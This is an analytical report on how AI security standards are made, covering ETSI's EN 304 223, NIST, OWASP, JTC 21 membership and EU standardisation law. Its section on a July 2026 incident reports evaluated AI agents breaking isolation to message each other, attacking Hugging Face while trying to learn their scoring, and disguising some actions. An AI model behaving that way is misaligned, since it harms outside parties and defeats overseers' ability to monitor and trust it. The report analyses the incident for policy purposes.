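Work on agents is more recent. In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public how to secure AI agents and launched an initiative to develop standards for agents. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the secure deployment of American AI among the centre's main tasks.

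NIST's most direct attempt at pre-standardisation is a pilot project on "zero drafts", which began in March 2025. A zero draft is a nearly complete proposal for a standard that NIST writes with public input and then gives to a standards body. AI standards take too long, and many people with relevant knowledge do not take part in standards committees. NIST wants to solve both problems, which is hard to do together.

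For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it. The standards body that receives the revised draft can still change it. In its slides, NIST places the project between doing research for future standards and helping committees write them.

The pilot covers two topics: public documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing and evaluation. NIST released a draft on documentation in July 2026, 16 months after it announced the project. Comments closed on 16 September, and the next version may be final. For testing and evaluation, NIST has published an outline. The draft that follows will give a general framework but no specific test methods, so it will not set a passing score.

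Britain took much the same approach to its Code of Practice, but it had chosen ETSI from the start. NIST has no guarantee that a standards body will accept its drafts, and a committee with many competing interests might rewrite them. NIST's approach may save time, but this can't be confirmed until one of the drafts has been through a committee.

### Open communities

The best-documented case of community text entering a formal draft comes from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Its AI Exchange is a free online guide to AI threats and defences, started in October 2022 by the Dutch software specialist Rob van der Veer. According to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, the project has over 300 pages of advice and more than 170 authors, and has contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and another 70 to prEN 18282. Its aim, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Exchange Charter*,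 is "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards".

Van der Veer, who represented the Netherlands in JTC 21's working group on cybersecurity, first brought the text to JTC 21. By February 2024, *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (van der Veer, 2024) described the content as "adopted verbatim" by JTC 21 for the AI Act.

OWASP had applied for official liaison status with CEN and CENELEC only a month earlier. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, a message to OWASP's board that May, van der Veer (2024) reported that the European countries had approved the application after a six-week vote. For about $700 a year per working group, OWASP could now see drafts, propose text and send people to meetings. OWASP had applied, he wrote, because the previous arrangement depended entirely on him and because some people in the committee had not taken OWASP seriously, since it was not a standards body.

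According to van der Veer's *OWASP's role in standardization* (2025), the working group approved its draft, which went to the Commission and EU countries for consultation on 7 February 2025. The formal national enquiry followed 15 months later.

OWASP made this easier by giving up its copyright in the AI Exchange, so a standards body can copy whole pages without asking permission or naming the source. The public may then have to pay for the result. In June 2026, the German standards body DIN offered the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090 from €233.60 (*ISO/IEC FDIS 27090*, 2026).

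Most of the evidence for this case comes from van der Veer, who founded the project and later became co-editor of the European standard. His account is detailed and consistent, and he gave much of it to colleagues who could have checked it. But "adopted verbatim" describes a draft from early 2024, and two years of comments may have changed much of the wording.

Other communities have looser links to formal standards. MITRE, the American research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. It includes case studies, which ISG SAI had struggled to find. Standards writers cite ATLAS or borrow its categories, but MITRE does not have to submit it to anyone for approval.

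The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry project within OASIS Open, a consortium that publishes its own standards. Google gave the coalition a map of AI security risks in September 2025, according to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). OASIS has tried before to have its work adopted as ITU-T Recommendations. In March 2024, ITU-T listed two OASIS formats for sharing information about cyberattacks among its draft Recommendations, but it had postponed approving them (ITU-T, 2024). The coalition could also try to have its work adopted by ITU-T.

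The IETF has a sister organisation for research, the Internet Research Task Force. Anyone can join its research groups, which publish documents but cannot set internet standards. Their ideas can become standards only if an IETF working group takes them up. For example, in January 2016 a research group on cryptography described two methods for agreeing on encryption keys, and in August 2018 the IETF included them in TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic. This route would suit the protocols that AI agents use to identify themselves to other programs, but it is less suitable for rules on how a company should manage its training data.

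### What happened to the gaps ENISA found?

In March 2023, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a survey of standards for AI security. Patrick Bezombes had co-chaired the CEN-CENELEC focus group and Scott Cadzow had just become chair of ISG SAI, so both knew the field first-hand.

They mainly argued that AI is essentially software, so general standards for information security and quality management could deal with many of its risks if somebody explained how to apply them. Data poisoning, for instance, is a form of data manipulation, which quality standards already cover without using the word "poisoning".

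The survey also described limits to this argument. The general standards apply to organisations rather than individual systems, so a company can run its security well and still sell a model with a weakness. Some models are too opaque for ordinary quality checks, and some defences were still research topics. Prompt injection, which the survey does not discuss, is another difficulty, because a language model cannot keep commands and data apart as ordinary software usually can.

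Several of the gaps they identified have since narrowed.

| Gap in March 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guidance on applying software security to AI | Largely filled by ISO/IEC 27090 and ETSI's implementation guide |
| Tracing data and models to their origins | Partly filled. ETSI published a report on tracing models in 2024, and EN 304 223 requires records of public training data but leaves the details optional |
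| Metrics and tests suited to machine learning | Partly filled by ETSI's testing report. The testing clause in prEN 18282 is still a draft |
| Checks on systems that keep learning in use | Partly filled by ETSI's specification for continuous assessment |
| Standards for the competence of auditors and testers | Partly filled. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) covers auditors of AI management systems, but not people who test a model's security |
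| A common terminology | Still open |

Advice on known attacks was the easiest gap to fill because researchers had already done much of the work. The gaps in testing and competence are harder to fill because people first have to agree on what counts as a good result.

### Duplication or competition?

Bezombes and colleagues accepted that some competition between standards bodies was inevitable but warned against having several sets of standards for the same property. They cited a separate study that had found more than 250 documents on AI standards. They could not read most of those still in development and had to judge them by their titles. A committee in the same position may discover late that another committee has already written what it needs.

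In 2026, people who used AI security guidance were still complaining about inconsistent definitions. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) describes a reader who opens ten documents from ten respected bodies and finds ten definitions of "AI risk". That April, OWASP, NIST, the Coalition for Secure AI and four other organisations formed MOSAIC to coordinate their work. One of their first tasks was to agree on what "safety", "security" and "risk" mean. ISO, IEC, ETSI, CEN and CENELEC were not among the founders, so MOSAIC may do more for guidance than for formal standards.

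ITU-T's X.2211 and ETSI's EN 304 223 divide an AI system's life cycle differently, which can affect users. X.2211 has six stages, from planning to operation and maintenance, while EN 304 223 has five phases, the last of which covers the end of the system's life. A hospital retiring a model that reads medical scans would find separate requirements for disposing of the model and its data in ETSI's standard, but no separate disposal stage in ITU-T's. The ITU-T study group may have covered disposal under maintenance, but the hospital cannot easily check while the text of X.2211 is restricted.

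The formal documents probably conflict less than their number suggests, because their drafters borrow from each other. X.2211 builds on two ISO/IEC documents, and ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282 both contain OWASP material. The overlap helps companies that have to use more than one of the documents. But when three bodies agree on a point, they may not have reached it independently, and an error in the shared text could spread to all of their documents.

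Competition has been useful where bodies made different choices. EN 304 223 mentions prompt injection only in its introduction, but ISO/IEC 27090 gives advice on it, so a supplier can use both. Competition also gave the British government a choice of standards bodies for its Code.

The least useful duplication is in describing attacks. ETSI, NIST, MITRE, OWASP, and ISO and IEC have all explained data poisoning, mostly in similar ways. Far fewer experts have worked on how to decide whether a defence against it is good enough. The most detailed attempt so far is in the unfinished prEN 18282.

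The table compares the routes, with ETSI's first.

| Route | Who may take part | What it produces | Who approves it | How it enters a formal standard | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI (ISG SAI, then TC SAI) | Members; the ISG also admitted others without a vote | Reports, then requirements | The group itself | National bodies vote on the committee's specification | Just over six years from first meeting to EN 304 223 |
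| ISO/IEC 27090 | Experts from national bodies, and liaison organisations | Guidance | National bodies | It is a formal standard itself | About four years |
| ITU-T X.2211 | Governments, other members and invited experts | Requirements | The study group, if no national delegation objects | Approval makes it a Recommendation | Nearly 33 months to determination; approval pending |
| CEN-CENELEC focus group | Invited experts | A roadmap | The group, as advice only | A new committee writes the standards | 27 months to the creation of JTC 21 |
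| NIST zero drafts | Anyone can comment | A nearly complete draft standard | NIST | A standards body adopts it as a proposal | 16 months to the first public draft |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Anyone can suggest text; the project selects its authors | A free guide | The project's leaders | Liaisons and committee members propose the text | About 16 months to reported use in a JTC 21 draft |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE and outside contributors | A catalogue of attack methods | MITRE | Committees cite it | No fixed schedule |
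| Coalition for Secure AI | Companies and open-source contributors | Risk maps, tools and guidance | The coalition | Possibly through OASIS | No known case yet |
| Internet research groups | Anyone | Research documents | The research group and its parent body | An IETF working group takes up the idea | 31 months in the encryption example |

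## Who writes these documents, and who is missing?

Five organisations founded ETSI's AI security group, and their people have held most of the known posts since. In a flyer about TC SAI, ETSI (2026) names Scott Cadzow as chair and Georges Sharkov, Alec Brusilovsky and Li Tieyan as vice-chairs, without giving their employers. Li was also a vice-chair of ISG SAI, where he represented Huawei.

Ordinary members are harder to trace. ETSI's flyer describes them only by type, as network operators, technology manufacturers, end users, and governments and regulators. The table combines the names of founders and officers with the credits for the main documents.

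| Group | Known role in ETSI's AI security work |
|---|---|
| Telecoms and equipment companies | BT, Telefónica and Huawei helped to found ISG SAI. BT provided its first chair and Huawei a vice-chair |
| Governments | Britain's NCSC was a founder, provided a vice-chair and led the report on training data. DSIT supplied most of the text of the requirements |
| Consultancies | Cadzow Communications was a founder, and Scott Cadzow has chaired both groups |
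| Research bodies | None among the founders. Researchers contributed indirectly, through studies for the British Code |
| Consumer, union and small-business bodies | None among the founders or the ISG's known officers |
| Leading AI developers | None among the founders, unless Huawei counts. The drafters cited documents from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Nvidia |

Huawei trains its own large models, so AI developers were not entirely absent, and others may have attended as ordinary members. But no company known mainly for its AI models visibly helped lead the work, even though such companies see more attacks on their systems than almost anyone else. Citing their published documents is a poor substitute for their participation, because companies can leave their failures out of what they publish.

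The consumer, union and small-business bodies could have taken part. ETSI's (2025) report on how it applies EU standardisation law explains that four European organisations, representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests, are full members for a reduced contribution of €2,100. They can vote, propose work items and chair groups, and an advocate they nominate sits on ETSI's Board. Their membership gives them the right to join TC SAI, but it doesn't show that any of them did.

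### Counting the experts on JTC 21

There is better data on JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that writes standards for the AI Act. The most detailed count is in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. It found 143 people who appeared to be members.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
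| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The investigators mostly searched LinkedIn for variations of the committee's name. They added people others had described as members, and a few from sources such as conference profiles. They could not confirm every membership, and the Commission told them that more than 200 experts were involved, so their list must have left out more than 57. They were a little optimistic in seeing no reason to expect bias in who was missing, because consultants sell their expertise and have more reason than civil servants to advertise a seat on a committee.

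The European Commission, by contrast, told the European Ombudsman in reply to an inquiry that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, but did not report how many people had answered. A year earlier, it had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

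Both counts could be roughly right. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants with company employees to get its 55% figure for industry. If all 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the corporate share would have been 38%. The dispute is partly about whom a consultant represents, which outsiders cannot check because consultants do not have to name their clients publicly.

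Company employees also sit on the national committees that decide how each country votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 30 of the 52 listed members of the Dutch AI committee came from industry. On the British committee, industry had over half of the 89 seats and civil society had two. An officer of one national committee said that in practice about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. If that is typical, membership counts are a poor guide to who writes the text.

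Civil society groups mainly lack time. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reported that most experts saw prohibitive barriers to taking part in setting the AI Act's standards, including the hours required, the complexity of the process and industry's dominance. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also describes a shortage of money and time among small businesses and many delegations from poorer countries.

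The Commission helps by paying the four European organisations about €4.2 million a year between them, but this has to cover standards on every subject, from toys to batteries. All four follow JTC 21. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management, and consumer experts sit in every working group.

### What the first drafters decide

People who join a committee late find many of the choices already made. ETSI planned for the recommendations in ISG SAI's problem statement to define the scope and timetable of the group's later work, according to Converge Digest, a technology news site. The plan was modelled on an earlier ETSI problem statement, which had strongly influenced the scope of ETSI's work on virtualised networks.

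*Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)* (Cadzow, February 2024) listed 12 work items for the new committee, nine of them inherited from the ISG. A university that had contributed to the ISG without joining ETSI could therefore have influenced the committee's programme, even though it could no longer attend its meetings.

The committee also chose the basis of its requirements early. In the same slides, Cadzow planned to turn the principles of the 2023 British and American guidelines into an ETSI specification, three months before the British government opened its consultation on the draft Code. Respondents could suggest changes to the provisions, but it was already late to propose a different starting point.

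European governments had more influence at that stage than the few European responses to the consultation suggest. Cadzow's slides list 21 agencies in connection with the guidelines, including the French, German and Italian cybersecurity agencies. But these agencies may have supported the general guidelines without agreeing to the 72 detailed provisions.

Another early decision was to leave out ethics. ETSI's guide to writing standards lists seven tests for a good requirement, including that it should be unambiguous and testable. Cadzow doubted that anyone could write an ethics requirement that passed them all. That is a fair argument, but TC SAI did not apply the tests consistently. EN 304 223 includes a requirement to "withstand" attacks that has no pass criterion, so it fails at least one of them. A consumer or patients' organisation might have asked why vagueness ruled out ethics but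 not this requirement.

Later participants can reverse an early choice, but doing so takes time. Some members of JTC 21 wanted to base its quality management standard on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI whose editor worked for Microsoft. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the argument delayed the start of work on the quality management standard by more than a year. The Commission eventually judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. It treats risk as a threat to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights.

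EN 304 223 similarly lets operators control risks in line with their own "corporate risk tolerance". A hospital's tolerance may differ from its patients'. The provision passed the national vote unchanged. A country that wanted to remove it could have submitted a technical comment, but that would have delayed the standard.

### Why did the AI Act request bypass ETSI?

Critics object that companies join ETSI directly, not through a national body, and that its rules allow votes to be weighted by how much each member pays. Large foreign companies can therefore gain influence without persuading a national committee. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the EU had "reportedly" left ETSI out of the AI Act request because American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there, but named no source.

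The European Commission has not confirmed this. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it describes its 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC and the amended version of 2025, but does not explain why it did not include ETSI.

There is also a practical explanation. CEN and CENELEC had set up JTC 21 in June 2021, so they had a committee for the whole subject when the first request came in May 2023. ETSI's AI security group was still an ISG, which could not do requested work. By 2025 ETSI had a suitable committee, but JTC 21 had already been working on the request for two years. The Commission also sent ETSI a request for the Cyber Resilience Act that year, so it evidently considered ETSI fit to write standards for EU law.

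Concern about company influence had nevertheless already changed the law. In December 2022, an amendment to European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), the EU's main law on standardisation, reserved three decisions for representatives of national standards bodies:

- whether to accept or refuse a request from the Commission
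- whether to accept the new work items needed to fulfil it
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting documents

The Commission may send requests only to organisations that follow this rule. According to the news site EUbusiness, the argument for the change was that national bodies are best placed to consult all interested parties in a balanced way.

Under the rule, bodies from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) make these decisions at ETSI. They have 25 days to accept or reject a finalised request, according to ETSI's guide for national bodies. British, Swiss and Turkish bodies cannot vote on requested standards.

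Under the amendment, company experts can still write a requested standard in an ETSI committee, and national bodies then decide whether to adopt it. The amendment did not apply to EN 304 223, which the Commission never requested. ETSI's members decided to start that work, and the British body was entitled to vote on the result.

### The case for ETSI's model

The people who know how to attack and defend AI systems mostly work for companies, and a committee without them would write requirements that nobody could meet. The Commission used this argument to defend JTC 21. It rejected holding JTC 21 to the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

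ETSI can also argue that it is more open than its critics suggest. Non-members may join an ISG, and anyone can download the finished documents for free, whereas most standards bodies sell theirs. National bodies vote on every European Standard, whether or not the European Commission requested it. The four European organisations can vote in ETSI's committees but not in CEN or CENELEC.

Company influence may be easier to limit at ETSI than in the CEN and CENELEC system. Companies in the same corporate group share one vote in an ETSI ISG, however many subsidiaries they have. Under CEN and CENELEC, a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had all supported the same point in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. An ETSI delegate also speaks for a named member,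 whereas JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert.

This is a good defence of ETSI's voting rules, and it weakens the claim that national representation limits companies' influence. It is less convincing about drafting, which depends on who can spare the time. A right to vote is of little use to a union with one AI specialist if the committee settled the scope two years earlier. EU law only requires standards bodies to "encourage and facilitate" the participation of all relevant stakeholders, which doesn't guarantee a balanced committee.

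Much of the research on this subject concerns the AI Act and fundamental rights, so it offers limited help in judging ETSI. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, whom Corporate Europe Observatory cites, point out that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Their point matters much more for questions such as how much bias to accept in software that sorts CVs than for a requirement to publish file hashes, which engineers can reasonably settle among themselves. But AI security also involves choices about acceptable risk, and the people who bear that risk have had no visible part in making those choices at ETSI.

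### Transparency and the next regulation

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to make public the affiliations of the experts who write harmonised standards, the clients of consultants, and meeting minutes. The Commission replied that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

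The CEN and CENELEC code of conduct also bars participants from identifying others without prior consent when they use information that is not in the official minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted this rule as a general ban on revealing who else took part. The Commission quoted the full sentence, which includes both conditions.

On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration, partly because the Commission reviews the substance of harmonised standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open. The review she relied on does not cover EN 304 223, because the Commission never requested that standard. Publishing a list of participants would be an easy improvement for such documents, and it would not exclude any company.

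The regulation may soon be replaced. The Commission evaluated it in 2025, consulted the public that autumn and proposed a replacement on 6 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times, the proposal would let other standards organisations contribute and is meant to widen participation by smaller firms. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source software, and expected open source communities to benefit.

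SMEUnited, an association of small businesses, warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposed EU regulation could reduce small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. Before the proposal appeared, the industry federation Orgalim had argued against recognising more European standards bodies because there were already too few experts. Small organisations face the same shortage, since they can join another committee only if they have someone to send. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the regulation, and in November the Swedish government was consulting on it.

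## Is the early stage worth its time when AI changes this fast?

Bringing more people into standards work usually slows it down, and the work on AI security took just over six years to go from a first meeting to a European Standard. Whether that was too long depends on how the harm from publishing a standard late compares with the risk of publishing it too early.

### Early, alongside or late

*The Six Dimensions Of Standards* (Baskin, Krechmer and Sherif, 1998) includes "When?" among six questions for anyone planning a standard. Researchers commonly distinguish three kinds of standard by their timing. An anticipatory standard comes before the products it covers. Engineers write a participatory standard while the first products are in development, and use those products to test the draft. A responsive standard records what already works in the market.

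*The diffusion of anticipatory standards*, by Byrne and Golder, reports that formal standards bodies moved towards anticipatory standards in the late 1980s to keep up with the computing industry. These early standards were meant to act as "change agents", guiding a market that might otherwise settle on a poor design because it came first. The paper examines only one case, an ISO/IEC framework standard for information resource dictionary systems, so it is weak evidence for how early a committee should start on AI security, a different field.

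A committee that writes a standard early knows little about how people will use the technology, so it may lock in a bad design. If it waits, it learns more, but by then companies have built products and signed contracts around whatever exists, and changing course is expensive. David Collingridge described this dilemma for technology in general in 1980.

An early mistake does the most harm in a standard that makes products work together, because no company can abandon a bad message format by itself. But most of EN 304 223 covers practices that a company can change without asking its competitors, such as how it protects its training data.

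A security standard can unintentionally commit developers to one design. ETSI's Provision 5.2.2-3 allows non-public training data only in training and development environments, which assumes that a company finishes training a model before using it. A fraud detector that keeps learning from a bank's transactions has training data in the live system, so the bank would have to call that system a training environment to conform. ETSI also defines training as exposing a model to "labelled data", although language models learn mostly from unlabelled text.

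ETSI's work falls into more than one class. ISG SAI's reports were mostly anticipatory, since few of the attacks they described had happened outside research papers. The group's framework for proof-of-concept projects was a step towards participatory work. EN 304 223 is largely responsive, and its introduction describes a mix of existing good practice and "novel measures". But its rule on limiting permissions was early. British officials had drafted it by May 2024, when few companies had AI agents to restrict.

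### Where the six years went

| Period | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| ISG SAI's first meeting to the problem statement | October 2019 to December 2020 | 14 months |
| Problem statement to TC SAI's first meeting | December 2020 to December 2023 | 36 months |
| TC SAI's first meeting to the specification | December 2023 to April 2025 | 16 months |
| Specification to European Standard | April to December 2025 | 8 months |
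| Total | October 2019 to December 2025 | 74 months |

The formal stage was the shortest. It took eight months, about a tenth of the total, and the national vote took only three of those months. Nearly half of the six years passed between the problem statement and the committee's first meeting. During that time, ISG SAI was writing most of its other reports.

The threat ontology took longest. TC SAI turned the ISG's report into a specification, ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), which came out in March, 65 months after the first meeting and one month before the baseline requirements. In 2019, ETSI had also planned to base its security testing guidelines on the ontology, which may be one reason the testing report did not appear until 2024.

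These figures measure elapsed time rather than effort. They also overstate how long the requirements themselves took. The European Standard came only 25 months after the British and American guidelines of November 2023.

However, most of the wording was already ten months old when ETSI adopted it, counting from the final British Code, or 19 months old, counting from the draft. ETSI's reference list also cites the 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks, although NIST had released a new edition in 2025.

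### Two doublings during one approval

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by a "time horizon". As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers give an AI agent a large set of tasks and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. They then fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. In its simplest form, the curve is

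P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can run.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. ETSI took 237 days, or 7.8 months, to turn its specification into a European Standard, and the provisions did not change. At the estimated pace, time horizons would have doubled about 2.2 times in that period, making the tasks that the best models could complete half the time about four and a half times as long.

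The 3.6-month estimate is more recent than ETSI's approval process, so it may be too fast for 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, which gives 1.8 doublings for the same period, or roughly two. METR's original trend, a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, gives roughly ten doublings over the six years, or a thousandfold increase.

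The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems fairly reliable, but the horizons are less so. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

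The amount of progress in a doubling of the time horizon also varies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

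The larger problem with the comparison for a standards committee is that time horizons measure what models can do rather than what can go wrong in systems that use them. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results. A hospital's scan-reading model does not become easier to poison because the newest coding agent can handle longer tasks, and prompt injection still works for the same reason it did in 2022.

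Capability does affect threats indirectly. Attackers can use better models, and some of METR's tasks involve cybersecurity. Companies also give more capable agents longer jobs and wider access, so a single failure can do more damage. But neither effect necessarily tracks the benchmark. A company might leave an agent's access unchanged for two years and then connect the agent to the payment system in an afternoon.

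A committee would learn more from counting how often someone demonstrates an attack or failure that its requirements do not cover. A possible example appeared seven months after ETSI adopted the standard.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of AI agents when many of them broke out of the exercise and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

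EN 304 223 is voluntary, so the incident can test what the standard covers but not whether OpenAI broke any obligation. It is also unclear whether the main model falls within the standard's scope, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype not intended for release. ETSI did not design the standard for academics who build systems only for research, but OpenAI is a company and ran the agents within its own infrastructure, which makes it both a Developer and a System Operator under ETSI's definitions. The duty to test models before release probably would not apply, unless OpenAI's own staff count as End-users.

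The table shows the provisions that fit the incident best.

| Provision | What it covers | Binding? | Bearing on the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6 | Granting only the permissions a system needs, after a risk assessment | Yes | Applies directly to the agents' access to other systems |
| 5.2.2-3 | Separate environments for development and tuning | Yes | Applies if an evaluation counts as development |
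| 5.4.2-1 | Logging system and user actions | Yes | Applies |
| 5.4.2-2 | Analysing logs for unexpected behaviour | No | Applies |
| 5.2.2-5 | Plans for managing incidents and recovering from them | Yes | Applies, but the contents of the plans are left open |
| 5.3.1-3 | Support for End-users and Affected Entities after an incident | No | Hugging Face does not clearly fit either definition |

The rule on permissions still calls for the right precaution, even though British officials drafted it 26 months before the incident, or about six doublings at METR's January rate. However, it depends on a good risk assessment. The agents communicated through a shared service that they had a legitimate reason to use, and an assessor might easily have approved that access without asking whether the agents could use it to reach each other.

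The provisions on logging hold up less well. OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Yet it had records, and investigators later worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. A company could meet ETSI's requirement to keep logs and still miss such an attack, because ETSI only recommends analysing them.

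Turning the recommendation into a requirement would help but would not be enough. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents also disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. No provision in EN 304 223 specifically requires an operator to stop an AI system from altering its own logs.

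The standard does not cover other parts of the incident. ETSI wrote it to protect AI systems from attack, but in July AI systems carried out the attack, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that an outsider had manipulated them. The standard has no requirements for how a model should behave when it cannot complete a task, or for agents that cooperate without permission. It also does not require a company's incident plan to include warning an outside victim.

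The committee's remit covers more than the standard does. ISG SAI's scope included AI as an attacker from the start. When TC SAI first met in 2023, ETSI said its main goal was to develop specifications against threats from the deployment of AI, including threats from other AI systems. The July incident falls into that category, although the group probably had in mind people using AI as a weapon.

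This is only one incident, and few suppliers will test a prototype's hacking ability. But ordinary companies also let agents use shared services and keep logs that nobody reads, so those two weaknesses matter beyond OpenAI.

### Three views of the preliminary stage

Supporters of the preliminary stage can point out that in 2019 ETSI found no agreement on what an attack on AI was. In its notice that year, ETSI also observed that a system that keeps learning may lose its security properties over time, so a test result might not stay valid. Requirements written then would have been based largely on guesses about who should do what.

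They would also have addressed the wrong systems. A European Standard from 2021 would probably have focused on classifiers and the four attacks in the problem statement. National bodies would have adopted it shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and ETSI would soon have needed to revise it. This is a good argument for waiting, but it less clearly supports writing reports in the meantime.

The terms have not settled since, either, so full agreement on them was evidently not a condition for writing a standard.

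The argument that ISG SAI's preliminary work was dispensable is persuasive, because British government guidance supplied the requirements and the group's reports had little visible influence on them. But the government did its own preliminary research and held a consultation, so the early stage still happened, mostly inside a department that could settle disagreements by itself.

That route was faster, but it needs a government willing to pay for the work and other countries willing to start from its text. Only those who notice the national consultation can influence the work early. If no government has taken up a subject, a temporary group at a standards body may be the only place to do the work.

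A third group would argue that formal standards are wrong for a subject that changes this fast, and that suppliers need guidance that experts revise continuously. OWASP's AI Exchange and MITRE's ATLAS can add a new attack as soon as their editors accept the text, and NIST can issue a draft without a vote. ETSI only has to review EN 304 223 every five years. At 3.6 months per doubling, time horizons would double almost 17 times in that period. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but the five-year rule is better suited to subjects that change more slowly.

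ETSI could revise the standard much faster than the rule requires. The time limits in its September 2026 procedure add up to 138 days for a finished revision that draws no technical comments, so the committee could revise the standard every year if it had an agreed text ready. Agreeing on the text takes longer, but the editors of a continuously revised guide also have to agree on theirs, though with fewer people.

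A fixed text also helps with contracts and assessments. A hospital that signs a three-year contract needs to know what the supplier has promised, and an assessor needs to know which version to check against. Frequent changes are hardest on small suppliers, who may have nobody to keep track of them.

The best arrangement is probably a stable standard that refers to guidance that changes more often. EN 304 223 already does this, but only through informative references, which a supplier can ignore. ETSI lists the OWASP AI Exchange for ten of the standard's 13 principles and MITRE ATLAS for five, both without a date. Under ETSI's rules, an undated reference means the latest version, so a reader who follows the link gets current advice on attacks that aren't in the standard.

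ETSI could make the link binding by requiring developers to test each model against a named catalogue of attacks, using the edition current when the model is released. The requirement would stay the same while the catalogue grew. But whoever edits the catalogue could then change what suppliers have to do without a national vote. Keeping the catalogue in a Technical Specification would leave that power with TC SAI, which has more legitimacy than an outside project but represents only its members.

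Some requirements don't need such an arrangement. File hashes, limited permissions and incident plans were sensible precautions before language models existed and will probably remain so. Lists of attacks and testing methods go out of date much sooner.

### What TC SAI is working on

Since the European Standard came out, TC SAI has published related documents, including two specifications on incident reporting in March 2026. ETSI's *AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) provides a global framework called the AI Common Incident Expression, and ETSI's *AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) provides a common container for the reports.

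The committee produced these two specifications fairly quickly. ETSI (2025) notified ITU-T of the new work item in August 2025, seven months before publication, but work had begun by May, when ETSI mentioned it in its comparison with the AI Act. The specifications therefore took at least ten months, compared with 16 months from the committee's first meeting to the baseline requirements.

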